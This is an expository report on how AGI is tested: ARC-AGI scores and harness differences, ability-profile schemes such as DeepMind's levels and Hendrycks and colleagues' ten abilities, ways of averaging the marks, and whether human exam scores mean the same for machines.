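Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for four years. The best program in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the puzzles. By early 2024, developers had scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score was still only about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A version OpenAI later released to the public scored 53%.

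Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the best models, including o3, solved 3% of it, a score Chollet and colleagues regard as little more than noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Models took even less time to beat ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

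| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | o3 preview | 76% and 88% | About $200 and $20,000 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
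| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |

In December 2026, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reported that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest had scored 91.25% and that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. These figures are less certain than the ones in the table because they come from a news site rather than ARC Prize itself.

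Chollet's original paper mentions computing and energy costs as other kinds of efficiency that a test could measure. Astra's cheaper run cost an average of about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it, so people were still about 20 times cheaper.

### What the two harnesses mean for equal conditions

GPT-6 Astra got both of its scores on the same games. The only differences were the amount of reasoning and the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit.

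The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

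OpenAI had complained about a similar problem in July. The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That score is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from harder, secret games.

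In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replies that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC, but that a harness containing knowledge about the test is not. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts as long as the companies report their settings and costs.

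The Standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, since both get the same treatment, but it is less obviously fair for comparing Astra with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and nobody would test her by wiping her memory after each move and letting her keep notes. The adapter is closer to her situation in that respect, although the human testers had no notes. So 99.9% is probably the better figure to compare with the human baseline, and 62.7% with other models. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses.

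With either harness, a larger inequality remains, because Astra started with whatever it had learned from an enormous amount of text and training. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so it needed less experience of the games than people did. But Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge (*P*) against a system just as it counts experience (*E*). Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Taken strictly, this would rule out every large language model. One could reply that *P* includes only relevant knowledge, and that knowing the history of France doesn't help with a maze. Knowing how thousands of other puzzle games work probably does help, though human testers who play video games have some of that advantage too.

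### Whether narrow programs can do well

Chollet warned in his original paper that ARC might be open to unintelligent shortcuts, and people soon found one. The best program in the 2020 contest tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples. Together, the contest's entries solved 49% of the secret puzzles, mostly by similar searches. Chollet and colleagues concluded that almost half the puzzles might not require abstract reasoning.

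ARC-AGI-2 was designed to resist search, and this apparently worked, since the 2020 winner scores only 1.6% on it. In ARC-AGI-3, the squared score heavily penalizes trial and error, and the foundation aimed to exclude levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Even so, the two leading programs in a 2025 preview contest worked by exploring as many actions as possible to find a win. The better one scored 12.58%, far below human performance but well above the best language models' scores at the launch.

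Developers can also gain skill at ARC by training a model on similar puzzles, which is a looser kind of contamination than having seen the test questions. They can have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the correct ones. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's output referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

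The foundation deliberately made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Memorising the public games therefore helps much less, but practising on similar games can still help. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder reports some grounds for suspecting that the model was trained on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning says this is consistent with training on data from the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

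The foundation's contests offer more direct evidence, because entrants build their systems specifically for ARC. Tufa Labs, which led the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June 2026, used a small open model that treats each game as a programming exercise, according to ARC Prize. It writes Python code to analyse the board, runs the code, makes a move and repeats. Tufa Labs later won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. This doesn't show that its system is better than Astra, since the contest uses a different set of secret games. But a small model inside purpose-built software could hardly do most of what people do, so a score above 70% evidently does not require general competence.

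ARC Prize responds by keeping these systems off its main ranking and looking for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing how a company trained its model, which companies seldom reveal.

### Whether the grids test eyesight

People see ARC's grids as coloured pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of numbers. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault therefore think that the test makes models look worse at reasoning than they are. They add that some puzzles rely on human conventions, such as reading a legend from left to right, and that others have ambiguous answers, which favours solvers who share the designers' intuitions.

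The foundation replies that perception is not the limiting factor in ARC-AGI-3. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. The higher score suggests that the model could perceive the grid, but the harness also let it analyse the grid with code, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception rather than planning governs results on ARC-AGI-3.

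Astra's results suggest that perception is not the main obstacle for the strongest models. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% when it lost its hidden reasoning between moves and 98.6% when it kept that reasoning. If Astra had been unable to make sense of the grids, keeping its reasoning would hardly have helped so much.

### What a pass would be worth

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people face. The foundation said at the launch that mastering the games would not prove AGI, so its caution is not a change of standard.

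Chollet was more hopeful in 2019. He speculated that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he admitted that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. The games also do not test every kind of human learning. The typical human attempt at one lasted about seven minutes, which is too short to show whether a system will remember what it learned a week later.

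Failing ARC should be more informative than failing the graduate physics exam, because ordinary people can solve much of ARC. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed largely because the harness kept erasing its reasoning, so an examiner has to rule out faults in the test before drawing conclusions from a low score.

### Starburst

Lenthall-Cleary, who wants a bar that most people can reach, has tried to build a test of learning that works for both people and machines. In the game Starburst, the player receives astronomical observations of an invented universe and has to work out its laws of physics. The player's instruments improve over 20 "eras", which makes the problem easier. The score is the era in which the player finds the laws, so a lower score is better. The observations come as text, which avoids the dispute about grids, and a background in real physics seems to help little.

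Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault originally designed tests for people, and they think everyone who tests machines should start with tests for people. If a person and a machine of equal intelligence get different scores, the test must be measuring something besides intelligence. They also object to reporting a single "human baseline". A model that scores 20% above the average person might be at the 60th percentile or ahead of every genius, and only the full range of human scores would show which.

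The post *Starburst* describes steady progress by AI models up to April 2026. GPT-4 solved the game in era 17. Lenthall-Cleary considered era 15 the first real test of reasoning, because from that era down the player has to discover a law that is almost certainly not in any training data. In February 2025 Lenthall-Cleary suspected, with low confidence, that o3 and its contemporaries would not reach era 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it less than two months later, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached era 10. Gaboriault had solved the game in era 6 and another friend in era 5.

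Era 9 is much harder than era 10, because from era 10 onwards the player has a complete map with every object labelled, while in the earlier eras it is difficult even to tell whether two sightings are of the same thing. Lenthall-Cleary expected this to delay the models by a year or two, but the results do not include the later models Opus 5 and Astra.

People play through the eras and have to decide when to answer, but for a long time models received one era at a time. Since Opus 4.6, models have received five turns of data and then chosen whether to answer or ask for more, which is much closer to what people do.

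The main weakness is the evidence. The game's creators run the tests and report the results themselves. Only three people have completed the game, in 12, 14 and 48 hours, which is far from the range of human scores that Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault demand of others. They acknowledge that they have very little data. Lenthall-Cleary's description of era 10 as the level of a "somewhat smart" person is an estimate. The creators also say the game seems to work because the models' results match their own intuitions, but this is a poor check on a test that is supposed to be more reliable than intuition.

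A shorter version may be easier to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro has mastered a two-hour game of the same type, but no model in the post has mastered a four-hour one. At the hourly rate ARC Prize paid its testers, testing 100 strangers on the four-hour game would cost about $31,000, not much more than Astra's run in the Standard harness cost.

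## The view that a profile of abilities should replace the pass mark

Starburst and a physics exam each produce a single score, which can't show both that a system is brilliant at mathematics and that it forgets every conversation overnight. Some researchers would therefore measure several abilities separately and publish all the results, much as a school report gives a mark for each subject. They still have to decide which abilities to measure and which people to compare the system with, and several of them also add the marks into a total.

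### Performance and generality

In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated a system's performance (how well it does a task) from its generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
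| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but only at the Emerging level for most other tasks, including mathematics, so they classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". The levels also settle some arguments about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived at level 1, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter at level 4. They think level 2 best fits most earlier definitions.

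Morris and colleagues define "skilled adults" as those who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. This makes level 2 (Competent) much harder to reach for some tasks than for others. If 90% of adults have a skill, the median person among them is at about the 55th percentile of all adults, assuming that everyone without the skill does worse. If only 2% have it, as might be true of reading X-rays, the median is at the 99th percentile. A system that was Competent at a long list of specialist skills would resemble the composite expert behind MMLU. If the list contained only things that most adults can do, level 2 would be close to Legg's minimal AGI.

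Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, as their definition requires. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, whether or not those people have learned to draw.

They also don't say which tasks the list should contain, what share of them a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. They do insist on a few kinds of task, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they want testers to keep adding more. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. Yet they also write that an examiner can deny a system a level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Those two statements are compatible only if the examiner has to find many such tasks.

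Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed their own scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to the DeepMind levels because these divide performance finely but treat generality as all or nothing. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. That seems right, because a system that can do half of what people do is neither narrow nor general.

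### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of abilities and defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its 33 authors include Marcus, who had told Legg that the average person was the wrong standard.

The abilities in the profile come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups two tests as signs of a shared ability when people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The designers of nearly all major individually administered intelligence tests now follow this model, whether or not they say so.

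Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
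| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
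| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from sight and hearing, since GPT-4 had neither. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, a weakness that Legg also describes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this weakness is perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

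The scheme describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means, as the authors accept, that two careful graders can reach different totals. An earlier version of their paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best-known profile of this kind therefore describes a model more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra may not have the same gaps.

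A well-educated adult would probably not score 100%. The example questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A historian might well miss the first and a chemist the other two. The scheme has 47 separately scored parts. If 95% of well-educated adults could get full marks on any one part, and their results were independent, only about 9% would get full marks on all of them. People who are good at one part tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but under the same 95% assumption it would still be well below half.

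Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say they left out the combined knowledge of all educated people, which avoids the worst of the composite-expert problem. But they also say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than someone with a college degree. So GPT-5's 57% is its share of full marks, not its share of a typical graduate's score, which might be 80% or 90%.

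### Adding up the marks

In the total score, a point for one ability counts the same as a point for any other. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets 90%, and so does a system with nine out of ten points in each. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the first system could have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, separates these two systems. The system with nine points in everything still gets 90%, but the other gets zero because one of its scores is zero.

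Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the ordinary average is too generous and the stricter ones are too harsh, and combines them. The starting point is a family of averages of the scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For scores of 80 and 20, the three averages are 50, 40 and 32. Fourati's final measure is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

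area score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*(*p*) d*p*

Scores of 80 and 20 give an area score of about 40. Fourati reports area scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%.

The next table applies the formulas to some invented profiles and to GPT-5's profile from the later version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Area score |
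|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90 | 63 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5 with one point out of ten for memory storage | 58 | 49 | 48 |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0, because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved the result, so the 16 is arbitrary. The area score is less sensitive, falling only from 24 to about 22 if the zeros are kept.

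The last two rows show a more serious problem. If a lenient grader gave GPT-5 a single point for memory storage, its ordinary average would rise by one point, but its area score would more than double. Fourati regards this sensitivity as a merit, and shows that raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% would improve its result considerably. A large reward for fixing a system's worst fault makes sense, but a system that remembers almost nothing is hardly better than one that remembers nothing. The area score therefore depends too much on the mark that graders are most likely to dispute.

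Fourati supports the area score by comparing it with results on reasoning tests. GPT-5's area score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% in two versions, and GPT-4's area score of 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because it involves only two models and a different test for each. Models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but this does not show that their abilities are now balanced.

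All the strict averages also rest on the assumption that no one who scores zero on any ability can be generally intelligent. Fourati says this explicitly of memory and perception. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, earned a college degree and wrote books. She would have scored zero for hearing, and so zero on the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, yet their scheme gives a fifth of the marks to sight and hearing. A missing sense is a much weaker reason to deny general intelligence than an inability to learn anything new, but the strict averages treat both zeros alike.

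One can also avoid averages. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result on any test in that family, and the system reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family. This removes the need to decide how to weigh mathematics against memory. But it replaces one pass mark with several, so fewer ordinary people would pass, as with Metaculus's four criteria. The paper's AGI level also requires a system to keep improving itself without help, which is not part of most definitions of human-level AI.

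### A profile without a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a scheme that lists ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Morris and Legg are co-authors.

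Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking a solid comparison with people. Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, an independent party should check them, and they should vary in format so that an oddity of one format does not decide the result.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school.
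3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The reference population is broader than Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adults, though it still leaves out everyone who did not finish school. The third step compares the system with people's actual scores, so nobody has to guess how well an educated adult would do.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but not of all ten together. If every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is below the median on all ten, so a system exactly at the median would beat only that small group on every faculty. Scoring above the median on all ten is also a stricter standard than typical human performance, because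 only one person in eleven would meet it.

Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If almost everyone recognises 98 to 100 faces out of 100, a system that recognises 97 will be near the bottom of the sample, although it is nearly as good as anyone. Readers would also need the raw scores to see this.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with three hypothetical systems because many of the tests it needs did not yet exist. They found large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public and so open to contamination. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to build the missing tests.

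The scheme also leaves out a system's speed and its habits, such as how readily it takes risks, though both matter to users. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They admit that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance at real work, so a company deciding whether to let a system run its payroll should test it on payroll tasks.

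### Whether tools should count

A model with a poor memory can compensate by keeping the whole history of a project in its context window, or by searching the internet for a fact it cannot recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

One objection is that marking a system down for using external tools judges how it works rather than what it can do. Morris and colleagues' first principle for defining AGI is likewise to judge capabilities rather than processes. People rely on diaries and address books, and we don't consider a doctor less intelligent for looking up a dose.

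Hendrycks and colleagues' best reply is that the workarounds are incomplete. Long contexts take a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and are inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks. A search engine can find the date of a battle, but not what a colleague said privately last Tuesday. A system could store private documents in a searchable database, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that looking up records can replace learning from experience.

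That reply is about results, so an examiner can check it without banning anything or deciding what counts as real memory. She could tell the system about a colleague's preferences, give it three weeks of other work and then see whether it still acts on those preferences. If it does so with the help of saved notes, it has done what people use memory to do. If its notes become too long for it to find what it needs, it will fail the task.

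Banning tools makes more sense when the aim is to find out why a system fails. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and companies often do not reveal how they work. But they point out that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can go online. They would decide case by case whether to allow tools, and would at least give the human participants the same ones. They acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model will therefore depend on its harness.

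### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any total score could correctly measure general intelligence, which they describe as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh the countless possible goals and environments. Someone could build a formula that gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula could give a very different result.

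GPT-5's total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up half of the total and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 68%. If the three memory abilities made up half instead, it would score 48%. Neither weighting is obviously less reasonable than giving all ten abilities equal weight.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have what they call strange intelligence, an uneven profile that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a surprising failure at an easy task does not, on its own, prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or communicate by echolocation, and it would be unfair to conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

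Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success. They deny that language models are AGIs just because the models can score above the human average on IQ tests. Skill at IQ puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people, but it need not do so in language models.

They also object to using people as the measure of general intelligence at all, since apes presumably have it but cannot spell. Like a similar objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, this is a weak argument against tests of AGI in the usual sense, though the question of how to weigh human tasks remains.

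An arbitrary total can still be useful if everyone knows the rules in advance. Officials could have drawn up the decathlon's points tables differently, but athletes accept the result because the tables are the same for everybody, and no one thinks the winner must be the best pole-vaulter. An AGI score could help compare models in the same way. It would be much less suitable for deciding whether a system is an AGI, because the answer would depend heavily on weights that could reasonably have been different.

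The point about strange failures also has limits. Burnell and colleagues say that a system which lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. This conflicts less with Chilson and Schwitzgebel than it seems to, because a faculty is much broader than a single task. Their argument covers a model that miscounts the letters in a word much better than it covers one that fails every kind of memory test, in every format, since the second model lacks something that people use in almost everything they do. A detailed profile helps an examiner tell these two kinds of failure apart.

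Even a profile depends on someone's choice of abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is based on factor analysis, which can detect an ability only if people differ in it, so the model may leave out abilities that all healthy adults share and a machine lacks. Burnell and colleagues also drew on brain imaging and studies of patients, which should help, because a patient who has lost an ability can reveal that it exists even if all healthy people have it to the same degree.

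## Whether an exam score means the same for a machine as for a person

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Because of this pattern, an examiner can test pupils in a few subjects and learn something about their ability in the rest. Whether this also works for machines is a factual question, and much of the argument about tests for AGI depends on the answer. Anyone who accepts a graduate physics exam as a test of AGI has to believe that a machine able to pass it could also do most other things.

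### Why exams work for people

Spearman attributed the pattern to a single quantity he called *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises what psychologists have found since. One factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Values of *g* from two sets of tests that look quite different correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment.

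Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman imagined it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, thought that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, so scores on any two tests correlate because the tests share some of those abilities. An examiner of people doesn't need to know who is right, because she relies only on the fact that scores correlate in the human population, and her next candidate will come from that population.

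An examiner can rely on what people have done before they sit the exam. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has spent years reading instructions, remembering last term's work, meeting deadlines and asking for help when she was stuck. The exam doesn't test these abilities because hardly anyone could pass without them. But a machine can get the same mark in a different way, as Chollet argued about chess.

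Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains that the question arises whenever a test is supposed to measure something that nobody can observe directly. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds, from educational measurement, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. So the same physics exam can be a valid test of general competence for people but not for machines.

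### How a machine can pass without the rest

The simplest reason an exam score can mean something different for a machine is contamination, where the test questions appeared in its training data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) recounts how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at GPT-4's results on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later. It had most likely memorised the earlier ones. Outsiders can rarely check for this directly. In October 2024, a survey of 30 prominent models found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of them.

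As with ARC, developers can also train a model on close imitations of the test questions. Branford and Kraft mention a suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks. They also report that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the collection of difficult mathematics problems, and had only a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train its newest model on it. OpenAI may well have kept that agreement, but a company whose model is tested on an exam it funded should make a firmer commitment.

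The scores reported for one AI system sometimes come from different models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Taken together, such scores are weak evidence of what any one of the models can do, just as two sisters' combined marks would be weak evidence of either's ability if one sat the mathematics exam and the other the French.

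Fresh questions and an honest developer remove these problems, but a model may still score well through broad recall. An exam covers a small part of its syllabus. A student with three months to revise cannot memorise everything that might come up, so she does better to learn the principles and work out the answers. A large language model has much less need to limit what it memorises. It may have read so many solved problems that even a new question resembles one of them, and it could then answer like the program in Chollet's example, which looks up the most similar stored situation. Wide recall is useful, but exams were designed for people, in whom it usually comes with understanding.

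Several results suggest that different things are difficult for machines and for people. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes a test in which models had to pick the correct version of a research abstract over an altered one. The models beat the experts in every branch of neuroscience, but across 200 items, the correlation between difficulty for an average model and difficulty for the human experts was only 0.15. Measurement error must explain part of this, since it lowers any correlation. Still, when a person answers a hard question correctly, an examiner can usually assume that she could answer easier ones, and a correlation near zero makes that assumption unsafe for a machine.

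A model's score also depends more than it should on the form of the question. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of models in surgical education, found that exam performance varied sharply with question format. *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI* describes a study in which DeepSeek-V3 and three other Chinese models each correctly answered more than 90% of the text questions in China's nursing licensing exam, but only 48–61% of the questions that used images to simulate a case. The models may have had more trouble interpreting the images than applying nursing knowledge, but work on a ward requires both skills.

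### Machines that sat human exams

In 2011, Noriko Arai and her colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the best-known early attempt to build a program that could pass a university entrance exam. The program, Todai Robot, was meant to win a place at the University of Tokyo, whose entrance exam is the country's most competitive. The team built separate software for each subject and tested it on mock versions of the national exam that applicants take first. It scored 511 out of 950 in 2015 and 525 in 2016. The 2016 score was 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, better than about three quarters of candidates if scores were normally distributed.

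That was enough for many Japanese universities, but not for Tokyo, and the team gave up the goal in 2016. The program was excellent at mathematics but mediocre at English. Arai thought it did not understand what it read, and she was alarmed that it had still beaten most of the students. When she tested schoolchildren's reading, she found that many of them also struggled with plain sentences from their textbooks. This suggests that some people also pass exams with less understanding than examiners assume, which complicates the comparison.

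In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle offered prizes for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and the best of several hundred teams scored 59%. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90% of the eighth-grade questions and more than 83% of the twelfth-grade questions on New York State's science tests. Most of the improvement came from language models trained on a great deal of text and then on science questions.

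Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, while the eighth-graders also had to write answers, read graphs and take a practical test with laboratory equipment. A child who gets 90% on the multiple-choice part can probably also measure out a liquid, so a teacher would learn little more from the practical. The practical would have been much more informative for Aristo, because a program can answer multiple-choice questions without being able to use the equipment.

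In March 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's results on a large collection of human exams. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the exams, and people marked the written answers. These are some of the results, with OpenAI's estimates of the percentiles.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US law) | 298 out of 400 | About 90th |
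| SAT reading and writing | 710 out of 800 | 93rd |
| SAT mathematics | 700 out of 800 | 89th |
| AP Physics 2 (introductory college physics) | 4 out of 5 | 66th–84th |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest, older pupils) | 60 out of 150 | 45th–66th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest, younger pupils) | 30 out of 150 | 6th–12th |

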